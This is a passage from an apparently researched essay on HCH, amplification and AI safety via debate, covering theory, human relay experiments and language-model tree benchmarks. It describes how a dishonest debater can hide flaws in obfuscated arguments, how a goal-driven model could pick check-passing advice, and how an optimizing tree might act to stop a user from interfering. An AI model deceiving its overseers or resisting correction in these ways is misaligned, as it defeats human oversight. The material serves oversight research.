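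Ascription universality would help here, but only against patterns that stay small. A tree needs more resources than anything it dominates, so universality would provide no assurance about a pattern that had spread through most of the tree's branches.

### Plans that nobody chose

Christiano's other worry was that the tree might start pursuing a goal by accident because of how its members phrase their questions. Suppose the root asks what the user wants, receives a description of the user's values, and then asks another node which behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions seem harmless, but the second node receives the description as if it were complete and certain, and looks for whatever scores highest. If the description is slightly wrong, the user will probably object to the plan, so a plan that keeps the user from interfering scores higher than one that doesn't.

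Christiano's alternative is to ask, "Given that my best guess about the user's values is V, what should I do?" A person asked this knows that V is only a guess about someone else's wishes, so they can suggest checking with the user. Christiano also wanted people to watch for signs of trouble as they work backwards from a goal. Anyone who reaches the step "make sure this human can't stop me" should realize that something has gone wrong. But in a finely divided tree, the same step might reach a node as a question about how to prevent interruptions to a process, without any mention of a human.

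eric_langlois considered this kind of mistake easy and tempting. People who want to make good use of a tree will naturally have it predict the outcome of each possible action and then rate the outcomes, and this fails if they misjudge some of them. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 is terrible but gets the highest rating. Someone who compares ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of including one of these, while someone who compares 100,000 is almost certain to include one. An error that would be harmless in a random sample therefore decides the outcome of a large search.

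He doubted that anyone could write rules that would reliably keep Hugh from making such mistakes, and thought that just asking Hugh to do his best would be very risky. Christiano partly agreed. He thought being sensible would clearly not be enough, and that people in the tree would need to understand which kinds of optimization make a system stop accepting correction. He thought an extremely cautious person might conceivably manage with current knowledge. But he expected things to go well only because he expected researchers to make progress on the theory.

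## Adding search: answers the tree can check but not find

People often recognize a good idea that they would never have had themselves. RSA-2048, for example, is a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two secret primes of about 309 digits each. A tree that tried every divisor would need more than 10^300 consultations to find them. But if someone gave the root the two primes, the tree could check them by multiplying them the way it multiplied 351 by 5019. This takes about 95,000 single-digit products, and anyone who knows their times tables can do each one.

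HCH with advice, one of the versions in *Towards formalizing universality*, gives a tree this kind of help. If we write Info(a, Q) for the score that the tree gives to a string of advice, a, on question Q, and Answer(Q, a) for its answer with that advice, the procedure is:

a* = argmax Info(a, Q)

answer = Answer(Q, a*)

"Argmax" means the highest-scoring string up to a set length. For RSA-2048, Info can give 1 to either of the two primes and 0 to every other string, and Answer finds the other prime by division. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a could be a complete proof. Info would send each line to a separate node, which checks that the line follows from the earlier lines it cites, and would give the proof a 1 only if every node said yes. A tree with a perfect search, and room for a long enough a, could have found the proof immediately in 1700, when nobody could have picked it out from all the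 other strings.

This version uses the search once, but in max-HCH every node can use it. Someone who has split a theorem into lemmas can ask for a proof of each, and someone scoring a proposal can ask for the most serious objection to it. The people in Yudkowsky's example, who know algebra but not calculus, might receive Hessian-free optimization as advice, instead of having to invent it, and find that it trains small networks quickly.

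### Strings that fool the test

The search returns whichever string scores highest, so it has the same risk that eric_langlois saw in comparing many plans. If Info wrongly gives full marks to one string in a billion, it will do so for about 1,100 of the roughly one trillion 40-bit strings, and longer advice makes this worse.

Factoring avoids this, since no wrong pair of numbers has the right product. Few other questions have such a strict test. The people who tried out Hessian-free optimization would have learned only how fast it trains small networks.

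Real systems also have no perfect search. A trained model would have to supply the advice, so the tree would receive only what that model could find. If the model had goals of its own, it could choose, from the strings that pass the tree's check, the one that best served those goals.

### Debate and the single path

One remedy is to add a second searcher that looks for flaws in what the first one proposes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI agents answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and that agent wins and the other loses. If one agent, Alice, recommends a holiday in Alaska, the other, Bob, might say that Bali is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that express passport service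 takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of argument without seeing a full comparison of destinations.

Irving and colleagues also use the example of counting primes. There are 172 primes below 1,024, 97 below 512 and 75 above. Suppose Alice claims there are 173. She has to say how many are in each half, and at least one of her counts must be false for them to add up to 173. Bob points to that half, Alice splits it again, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single number. Alice may have to insist that 1,003 is prime, and the judge can check that it is 17 × 59. A tree that counted the primes by repeated halving would have 1,024 nodes at the bottom, but in the debate the judge checks only one. For numbers up to 2^60, about a billion billion, the debate would take 60 rounds.

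The same method decides quantified formulas. Alice picks a value for each "there exists" variable, Bob picks one for each "for all" variable, and the judge checks the completed formula. If both play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when the formula is true. Every PSPACE problem reduces to deciding such formulas, so a polynomial-time judge can decide any PSPACE problem by watching a perfectly played debate.

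An extra rule, cross-examination, extends this further. It lets a debater question a copy of their opponent that doesn't know which part of the argument is in dispute, so a liar can't adjust the details to fit the dispute. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), this raises the class from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP consists of the problems in which every "yes" has a proof of at most exponential length that one can check step by step. It includes everything that plain HCH can decide.

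The judge has to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that she got wrong. The judge reads that gate's number, its output and its two inputs, which take about log₂ s + 3 bits for a circuit with s gates, or 23 bits for a million gates. They also prove that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, the amount the judge reads for any PSPACE problem grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

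Real debaters have limited computing power, unlike the debaters in the theorem. To catch Alice lying about the number of primes up to 2^60, Bob has to know the correct count for each half of the range. Irving and colleagues offered their theorem only as an analogy. Their central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they considered whether this is true an empirical question.

### When nobody can find the flaw

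Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. Fast tests can show that a number is composite without finding its factors, so both debaters know she is wrong. She divides the possible divisors up to the square root into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. One of these ten statements is false, but Bob can only guess which, and he will probably guess wrong. If he could always tell, he could keep narrowing the range until he had the factor, and he would have solved a problem that modern cryptography relies on being hard.

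Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). They thought a judge might see through the RSA argument because it looks so different from an honest proof, but they believed they could build less conspicuous arguments for every physics question they were studying. The dishonest debater picks a related claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues that the claim supports the answer, and repeats this many times. If the answer is wrong, some of the claims will be false, and the debater can use them as premises without knowing which are false.

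Such an argument is hard to detect by looking at individual steps. Suppose a conclusion requires 100 steps to all be true, and each has a 99% chance of being true. The chance that the conclusion holds then depends on how the errors are related.

| How the errors are related | Chance that a given step is true | Chance that all 100 steps are true |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one step is false, and nobody knows which | 99% | 0% |
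| Each step is independently right or wrong | 99% | 37% |
| All the steps stand or fall together | 99% | 99% |

In the first row, a judge who checks one random step per debate finds nothing wrong in 99 debates out of 100. The judge would need 299 such debates for a 95% chance of catching the flaw, and reading all 100 steps would be quicker. Neither method is practical if the argument has a billion steps.

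Bob can truthfully say that the argument must have a flaw, although he can't locate it. But if judges accept this, a dishonest Bob can say the same about any long, correct argument. Barnes and Christiano saw no general way to distinguish the two cases. For the honest side to win, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

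They concluded that if the debaters have only polynomial time, we can trust only conclusions in the class MA. These are roughly the conclusions for which a debater could write out a whole proof that the judge could check using random choices. This is far less than NEXP.

Idealized HCH doesn't have this problem, because it visits every branch and would find the false step. The problem affects versions with a limited budget. If Info can check only a sample of the steps in a proposed argument, it will usually give full marks to an argument with one hidden flaw.

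### Writing out the whole argument

Alice can hide a flaw from Bob because she expands only the part of her argument he asks about. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) have the debaters write out everything in a form that people can judge, so Bob can check every step with about as much work as Alice put in. They prove that the honest side can win with polynomial computation, even against an exponentially powerful liar. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the task is, so a person might read only a few sentences of a long contract.

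However, someone has to write the full argument. A programming model, for example, would have to document how and why each piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument people can judge may be far too long to write, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

### Bets on where the flaw is

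*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) goes back to following one path but no longer asks Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, says how probable each one is and how they depend on each other. Alice picks a sub-claim and bets that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that sub-claim. Each round also tests whether Bob's new probabilities are consistent with his previous one. At the end, a person judges the last claim. Alice gains if Bob is off in the direction she predicted and loses if he is off in the other.

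Suppose the 100 steps contain one false step that nobody can locate, and Alice divides them into ten groups of ten. Bob says that the conclusion is false and that each group has a 10% chance of containing the flaw. When Alice picks a group, he gives each of its steps a 99% chance of being true, which is consistent with his other figures. If Alice bets that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 when the step is true and loses 0.99 when it is false, so on average she gains nothing.

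If all 100 steps are true, a stubborn Bob could give the same figures. An honest Alice can safely bet that they are too low, but she gains only 0.01 per debate. With a million steps she would gain only a millionth, and training would need an enormous number of debates to detect the difference.

The theorem therefore guarantees honest provers a useful reward only if their arguments are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, however the changes are related. For example, suppose the conclusion holds only if ten groups are all right. If exactly one group, chosen at random, is made wrong, each group's answer changes with probability 10% but the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 10.

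Now suppose 8 out of 12 studies find that a drug works. Two of those eight would have to be flawed to remove the majority. If the two are picked at random, each of the eight has a 25% chance of being flawed, so ρ is 4. The number of debates that training needs to get a useful signal grows as ρ^d, where d is the number of levels. With five levels, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4, compared with about 250,000 if all 12 sub-claims had to be right each time.

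The theorem also assumes that Alice knows the correct answer to every sub-claim that comes up, and that each claim has only a few sub-claims. Each additional sub-claim per level multiplies the bound on Bob's work by about eight. Under these assumptions, an honest Alice can always secure a minimum reward. If Alice often lies, some Bob with not too much more computation than hers can keep her average reward below an honest Alice's. When Alice commits to a strategy and Bob adapts to it, she does best by answering almost all questions correctly. The guarantee is about averages, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular question.

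If Alice is right but has only an unstable argument, she will usually lose, so the protocol errs on the side of caution. An earlier version's definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem, which three of the present authors found and corrected. The July 2026 version uses the definition above.

Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary that predates the correction. But she didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, because stability excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof. The corrected definition allows some accumulation, but a long chain in which every step must hold still earns Alice very little.

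Irving confirmed in the same thread that Bob must know what Alice knows. If she is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to use arguments he can't defend against, so Bob needs something like ascription universality with respect to Alice.

The proof establishes that a suitable Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs him needs the correct answers, so nobody can run it, and ordinary training would have to find him another way. Guan and Hou tried this in *When Debate Fails* (2026) with Llama models of one to eight billion parameters, which debated questions about long passages. Bob's probabilities didn't reliably become more accurate, and Alice's average reward stayed around or below zero. Her sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou don't consider this a refutation. Their models were small, their debates were shallow, and they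 didn't test obfuscated arguments.

Stability also matters when there is no opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies a single prover who reports the result of a computation that relies on many human judgements. If the result would be the same with a small fraction of the judgements wrong, the checker needs to verify only some of them. With a tolerance of 1%, the checker verifies on the order of 100 judgements, however many the computation used. The paper also cites a proof that no such method works for all computations. If a single wrong judgement can change the result, the checker has to verify every judgement.

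### Questions that checking does not settle

Mathematical proofs are unstable, but computers can check them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write their mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language in which a program checks every line and catches any false one, however long the proof is. A tree with a strong searcher could then use theorems that its members would never have proved, as long as the searcher can find the proofs and write them in Lean.

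For empirical questions, the tree needs several pieces of evidence and must confirm that they are independent. If twelve studies used the same faulty instrument, they can all be wrong for the same reason.

Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions depend on arguments that are neither short nor robust enough to check in these ways. Experts can often be 90% confident of an answer without being able to write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could verify. Barnes cites Christiano's example of a system that learns to translate without ever seeing a text alongside its translation. The evidence for its choice of a word may be spread over millions of sentences, so no searcher could put it into a string of advice that the tree could check.

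Google DeepMind's overview cites a 2019 suggestion by Irving and Askell that debate helps only judges above a minimum level of ability, a requirement much like the universality threshold. Irving also described amplification and debate as faster ways to evaluate a computation that could in principle follow every branch. If the people in that computation share a bias, the full computation may be wrong, and following a single path won't correct it. He was particularly concerned about plans to have AI systems do safety research under this kind of supervision, because people "love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

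## Experiments with people who each see part of a problem

Christiano hoped that experiments would settle whether people can divide up their thinking, and researchers working with Ought began running them in 2018. Their groups were tiny compared with HCH, and the participants were different people, not copies of one person. But each participant had only a few minutes or a few hundred characters of text to work with, which is roughly Hugh's situation.

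### Ten minutes per programmer

Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers took part in relays. Each worked on a problem for ten minutes, then handed over a shared document of notes and a code editor to someone who had not seen the earlier work. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both a mathematical idea and a working program. The website checks answers automatically, and each relay ended when someone found the correct answer.

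One simple puzzle of this kind is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. There are 190,569,291, far too many to list by hand, but a short rule makes them easy to count. The number of ways to make n from numbers no larger than m is the number of ways that don't use m, plus the number of ways to make n − m from numbers no larger than m. A player who finds this rule can ask the next player to turn it into code, and the next player doesn't need to know what the code is for. But someone has to find the rule within ten minutes, including the time spent reading the notes.

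The volunteers started 40 problems and solved four in 48 hours of combined work. The organizers estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Even at 90 minutes each, 48 hours would have been enough for 32 problems. The comparison is rough because no control group worked alone. Most players tried only a few problems and had little chance to get better at the format. Fifteen of the problems also went to five players or fewer, who had at most 50 minutes between them.

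The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for almost seven hours and failed, probably because of one wrong line of code. Their program kept a checklist of the digits in a number, and that line entered the first digit incorrectly. To find the mistake, a player had to understand both the problem and the program, which was hard to do in ten minutes.

One participant remembered opening ten-page documents with no clear next step. A few times, reading the problem and earlier attempts took the whole turn. This participant made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Participants began to label their notes and cross out dead ends, and some spent their turns tidying up and listing next steps.

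According to a second-hand account, the usual way to solve a problem was for one player to ignore the notes and do all the work in a single turn. If so, some of the four successes are not evidence that people can divide such work.

A relay also differs a lot from a tree, because every player saw the whole problem and received all the earlier players' notes. The organizers accepted that their results would matter less if splitting a problem into separate questions turned out to be important.

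### Judging an argument one step at a time

In 2019, Ought ran experiments with software that showed each participant a single node of a tree. Ought also changed the task, so that participants judged experts' answers instead of producing their own. In one design, a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to decide what a critic thought of a music album. Two experts had read the whole review, and one of them was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. For each question, a new judge decided which expert's reply to believe, and could ask further questions in the same way. By October 2019, more than 60 people were working on Ought's experiments, for a combined total of over 150 hours a week.

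*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports an experiment with fixed arguments. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert also wrote an argument for the claim. Quotations from the review supported the claim directly in a tree of depth 1, while in a tree of depth 2 they supported subclaims, which supported the claim. Another expert added quotations that undermined each step.

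Judges who had not read the review saw one step and estimated how likely its claim was to be true. At least four people judged each step, and the claim counted as true only if every step passed. The analysis used 2,722 judgments.

| Depth of the tree | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Claims classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (claim only) | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
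| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%, so the arguments seem to have helped. But the researchers chose the pass mark for each depth and the way of combining judgments after seeing the data. When they used the median judgment and a pass mark of 75%, accuracy at depth 2 fell to 55%. The gap between depths 1 and 2 is also only one or two claims, and some judges at depth 2 saw more text. The experiment therefore gives almost no evidence that deeper trees do better, which is what defenders of HCH most need to show.

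One claim the judges wrongly accepted was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the whole review could tell that they were immature adults, since one was a college graduate, but this evidence was scattered through the text and hard to fit into a 200-character quotation. With a fixed pass mark of 50%, the judges accepted nine false claims. For eight of them, they missed that part of the claim had no support at all, which is hard to notice when you see only a small piece of the text.

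True claims failed for a similar reason. A reviewer may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film innovative without calling it that, and no short quotation shows that the film is innovative. Ought expected larger trees to handle such cases better.

But if every step must pass, larger trees have more chances to reject a true claim. The trees of depth 2 had 4.2 steps on average, and a tree of depth 5 with the same branching would have more than 150. Even if judges independently passed 99% of sound steps, they would accept only about a fifth of the true claims at that depth. The real judges were much less consistent, and often disagreed widely about the same step. Using more judges per step would reduce the effect of random disagreement, but wouldn't catch gaps that most people overlook.

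The experiment tested only half of what a tree has to do. The judges had to evaluate a division of the problem, but the people who built the arguments had already found that division after reading the entire review.

### Arguments about a story

Ought's judges never saw the full text. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether other people's arguments help judges who can look at the text only briefly. Judges chose between two answers to each question about a long passage. Writers had argued for each answer, and professional writers had then replied to those arguments. The writers of the replies earned a bonus when the judges picked their side, whether or not it was right.

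The researchers recruited 32 judges and kept the better half after a pilot. These 16 had up to five minutes for each judgment. They saw the passage and short excerpts from it in both conditions, but saw the arguments in only one.

Judges could give an answer or abstain. Those who saw no arguments were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. Those who had read both rounds of arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The arguments still made no significant difference when the researchers changed the payments to give judges more reason to abstain.

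Poor writing probably doesn't explain this result, since raters scored the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average. In one story, a machine carries a group of people away in an alien ship, and the question is what the ship's main concern is. The correct answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters. A writer defending the wrong answer argued that the masters were probably bounty hunters, because bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The reply was that the story never mentions bounty hunters. As with the film reviews, the judge has to confirm that something is absent from a text they don't have time to read.

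In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues had already found no benefit from a single round of arguments. Judges were more accurate, though, when someone else had picked out relevant excerpts from the passage. This is mildly encouraging for trees, because a node can easily ask for relevant sentences.

The judges in these experiments could understand every sentence of the story and lacked only time. The researchers thought debate might still help with highly technical questions, where a judge who had all day might not know what to look for. The debates were also very short, at two rounds. The debate about counting primes took ten rounds to reach a number the judge could check, whereas the judges here still had to weigh two interpretations of a story when the debate ended.

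### What companies already show

The critic who expected an HCH tree to behave like an economy thinks the relay's failure was easy to predict. In a forum post that he admits is one-sided, he argues that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen employees has seen how badly people divide up problems. Companies would make a lot of money by doing it better, so he expects they would have found a good general method if one existed.

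One of his examples is a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows what the business needs but little about law, and the lawyer knows the law but not the business. Even if the two can talk for as long as they like, he expects that an owner who also knew the law would write a much better contract. He says the same of product designers who can't program and the engineers who work with them.

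An engineer who replied to the post explained why this happens. In a team of ten people designing a device, everyone had to keep explaining things to everyone else until their knowledge largely overlapped. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser was to change the algorithm, and sometimes a problem with a chip disappeared once someone realized that the customer wanted something slightly different. The engineer was sure that such a project would collapse if 100 people each worked on it for a tenth of the time. A tree that assigned the laser to one person and the algorithm to another might miss the better solution, because neither person would know it existed.

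Another commenter objected that companies do things no individual can, and that the most valuable ones tend to have many employees. The critic replied that 100 people can obviously do more in a month than one person, if only because they can let one member do the whole job. The question is whether they can succeed when each person does only a small part. Large companies don't test this, because their employees stay for years and can spend months on one problem.

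He accepts that some problems divide well, as in production lines and in competitive markets with many interchangeable products. He would also be "a lot more optimistic" about mathematics than about "anything touching the real world". The relay gives some reason to doubt his optimism about mathematics, because its puzzles were mathematical and the players still struggled. *Making Better Use of the Crowd* (2016), a survey of crowdsourcing, adds some promising cases in which people and machines work together, including live captions for conversations, conference planning, and writing and editing. Captioning is easy to divide because someone can transcribe one sentence without knowing how the conversation ends.

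The critic thinks such examples don't help HCH much, because a plan that relies on dividing problems has to divide the subproblems at every level, and one that people can't divide is enough to block it. This is too strong. An indivisible subproblem blocks the tree only if it is too large for one consultation and the tree can't find another way to the answer. In the multiplication tree, for example, no one divided 3 × 5019, because a single node could work it out. Still, it would be surprising if a plan that needs a tree to do years of varied research met no such obstacle.

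### Whether copies would cooperate better

Several people replied that HCH would lack the main defects of real institutions. One pointed out that economic theories of why firms exist and why markets are inefficient depend on people having different interests. If everyone wanted the same thing, most of those inefficiencies would disappear. All the copies of Hugh presumably want to answer the question. The tree can also use as many coordinators as it needs, because it doesn't have to pay each one as a company does.

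The critic answered that coordination is difficult even among people who share a goal, because they don't know enough about each other's work. Prices, usually described as a way to align people's interests, also carry information. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people that had plenty of trouble coordinating, even though hardly anyone tried to take undue credit.

Someone supported him with an example from a shared house early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The housemates spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They then agreed that each person could do as they liked if they estimated the risk of infection and paid the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. The negotiations mostly stopped. The housemates had trusted each other to be honest from the start, so the prices must have helped in some other way, probably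 by making it easy to see what each activity cost the others.

The person who had raised the economic argument agreed that such information is costly to gather, but didn't see why this would matter for a tree with unlimited free labour. The critic answered that companies would hire many more coordinators if they were so useful. Since coordinators don't take up most of the budget, he argued, each additional one must soon add very little. He also noted that managers may avoid hiring people who would compete with them for influence, which would weaken his argument.

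Neither side had direct evidence about large groups of people with identical goals, because no such groups exist. The house and the start-ups show that goodwill isn't enough, but an enormous amount of extra labour might still solve the remaining problems.

The critic accepted another defender's argument that a tree built from copies of one AI model could use a much more sophisticated system of notes, checks and standard questions than a company could. Teaching an elaborate way of working to every employee takes longer as a company grows, but the tree's designers would need to develop it only once. The critic replied that if this is why HCH would succeed where companies fail, its defenders should say so prominently and prioritize testing such systems on people.

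The same defender noted that 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions per node approximate an organization of 2^100 members, which could use strategies that no company can. The critic saw no reason to expect this to help, since real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He thought a group of his own copies would do fine, mainly because it wouldn't use very many of them.

### From small trials to large trees

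This defender had also predicted the relay's difficulties before anyone played it. For one hard puzzle, he expected the relay to be at least 50 times slower than one person, which would mean more than 1,500 ten-minute turns. He thought the relay might solve an easier puzzle, perhaps because the fifth player would ignore everything the first four had written. He later said he would have been much more optimistic with 30 minutes per turn. Since he and the critic both expected the relay to go badly, the result gives little reason to favor either view.

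They differ about what a slowdown means. If dividing the work always makes it 50 times slower, a tree in which each node asks two subquestions can make up for this with six more levels, since 2^6 is 64. If the slowdown grows quickly with the difficulty of the problem, no tree of practical size can make up for it. To find out which is the case, researchers would have to measure the slowdown on problems of increasing difficulty, which neither the relay nor the film-review experiment did.

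The relay is also weak evidence about practised workers. In one proposal for a real consultation tree, a research team spends a long time experimenting with ways to split questions, then writes a manual that every worker studies carefully. The relay's volunteers had to invent their conventions during their ten-minute turns. It would have been fairly cheap to train a group of them for a few weeks and rerun the relay.

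Practice might help more than being copies of one person. The participant who described the ten-page documents said the relay felt much like returning to their own project after a break, having forgotten to write down what to do next. A copy of Hugh would understand his abbreviations and trust his judgement, but would still have to read the notes.

In another discussion, a commenter said that Ought deliberately chose very demanding goals, such as having people who haven't read a textbook solve its hardest exercise. Success would have been strong evidence that trees can do difficult work, but failure would show only that these people couldn't do it with these instructions and this budget. The person they were talking with agreed that iterated amplification might work even if no group of people ever passes such a test. This is reasonable, but it means that defenders can't cite the lack of a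 decisive failure as evidence that HCH would work.

Both sides need trials with thousands of identical workers who have all learned the same manual. Nobody can hire such people, but a researcher can call the same language model thousands of times.

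## Experiments with trees of language-model calls

If five copies of a model discuss a question and answer it better than a single copy does, the discussion may have helped, or five attempts may simply be better than one. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) separates these effects using figures from an earlier study of debates between five copies of a model. Over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a copy working alone was right 67.0% of the time on average, and the debaters were right 71.5% of the time. A majority vote on the answers they gave before the debate was right 74.7% of the time, so the extra attempts had helped and the discussion had lowered accuracy.

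An experiment on how capable a tree can become should therefore hold the model and the total computation fixed, change the size or shape of the tree, and measure whether performance rises, levels off or falls. For example, one node could use 10,000 tokens, or ten nodes could use 1,000 each, and the comparison would then be repeated with larger budgets. Defenders of HCH don't claim that a tree is efficient, so a tree that does worse than one node at every budget but keeps improving would support them more than a tree that does better but then stops improving.

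Few studies control the budget this strictly. When a team uses more computation than a single model and wins, the extra computation may be the whole reason. We can still learn from a loss, because the extra computation can't explain it.

The earliest experiments had other aims. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification only on algorithmic tasks. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained a model on a much messier task, summarizing passages of a book and then summarizing the summaries. They considered this a form of iterated amplification, with two differences. They began by training the model on the lowest-level tasks, and they fixed the way a book was divided in advance, so the model never had to work that out.

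### A model that consults itself about a long text

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) built a tree of model calls for texts too long for a model to read. The text is stored in a programming environment as a variable, which works much like one of Ought's pointers. The root model receives only the text's length, a short extract and instructions for accessing the rest. It writes Python code that cuts the text into pieces, sends questions about them to other model calls, and stores the replies in new variables.

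The researchers varied how deep the tree could go. At depth 0, the root can write code but can't consult anyone. At depth 1, it can consult ordinary model calls, and at depths 2 and 3, those calls can have their own programming environments and make further calls. The table gives scores out of 100 on four tasks:

- CodeQA asks questions about a collection of program files.
- BrowseComp-Plus asks questions whose answers draw on several of 1,000 documents.
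- OOLONG requires a judgement about almost every line of a text, such as whether the line asks about a person or a place.
- OOLONG-Pairs asks about almost every *pair* of lines.

| Root model and greatest depth | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct call | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
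| GPT-5, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, direct call | 20.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

On BrowseComp-Plus, the score rises from 0 to 88 at depth 0, where the root cannot make further language-model calls. A direct call scores 0 because the documents contain at least six million tokens and GPT-5 can read only 272,000. Most of the gain comes from the outside memory and the code for searching it, not from the tree. A single coding agent with the documents in a file scored 94.

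OOLONG is better evidence for consultation, because telling what a question is about takes a reader rather than a keyword search. Models that couldn't make further calls relied on keywords, but Qwen3-Coder could use such calls to have each line judged separately. This also makes it manageable to answer questions about pairs of lines. A text of 1,000 lines has 499,500 pairs, but a tree can classify each line once and then use a short program to work out the pairs.

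On OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5's score rises with each increase in depth, while the average cost per question is $0.33 at depths 1 and 2 and $0.39 at depth 3. This is close to what defenders of HCH hope for, which is that deeper trees do better for about the same money. But the task has only 20 questions, and costs varied widely between runs. Also, only the root call used GPT-5, while the calls below it used the smaller GPT-5-mini, and the depth was a maximum that the model didn't have to reach.

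Qwen3-Coder's score on CodeQA, by contrast, fell from 66 to 44 with greater depth. Zhang and colleagues attribute its losses to frequent programming errors, which every call with its own environment can repeat. They also had to warn it against consulting too much, because it would otherwise make thousands of calls for basic tasks. We would expect these results if GPT-5 is above some threshold and Qwen3-Coder is below it. However, greater depth helped Qwen3-Coder on BrowseComp-Plus, so any threshold must depend on the task. It also depends on the design of the tree, since a person in HCH wouldn't need to write Python.

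Training can make up for some of a model's weakness. The researchers trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 examples of a larger model doing this kind of work on unrelated tasks. The smaller model's scores on the four tasks improved by a median of 28%.

Zhang and colleagues also tried puzzles made up of many interdependent subproblems, this time with GPT-5.2. In one version, the prompt included hints about how to divide the problems.

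| Subject | Direct call | Tree of depth 1 | Tree with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |

In mathematics and computer science, the tree did far worse than a direct call until people explained how to divide the work. The nodes could evidently solve the pieces, but the model at the root had not found a good way to divide the problem, so people supplied part of what HCH is supposed to produce. The large gains in chess and logic may not come from consultation either, because the direct call had no Python environment to run a search in.

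### One thinker and several on the same budget

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single models and teams the same allowance of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning. The questions required several facts in sequence, such as who directed a film, where that person was born, and which river runs through the town.

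They also offer a theoretical reason to expect the single model to win. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single model can read, and M the messages that members of a team pass on. If the team produces M from C alone, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarizes, so an ideal reader of C does at least as well as an ideal reader of M. The argument doesn't apply when C is too long to read, which is the case trees are meant for, and real models aren't ideal readers.

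The table gives average accuracy over two sets of questions and four models. In the pipeline, workers handle steps one after another. In the version with parallel subtasks, which is most like HCH, a planner splits the question, separate workers answer the parts, and another call combines the replies.

| Thinking tokens allowed | One model | Pipeline | Parallel subtasks | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
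| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 38.0% |
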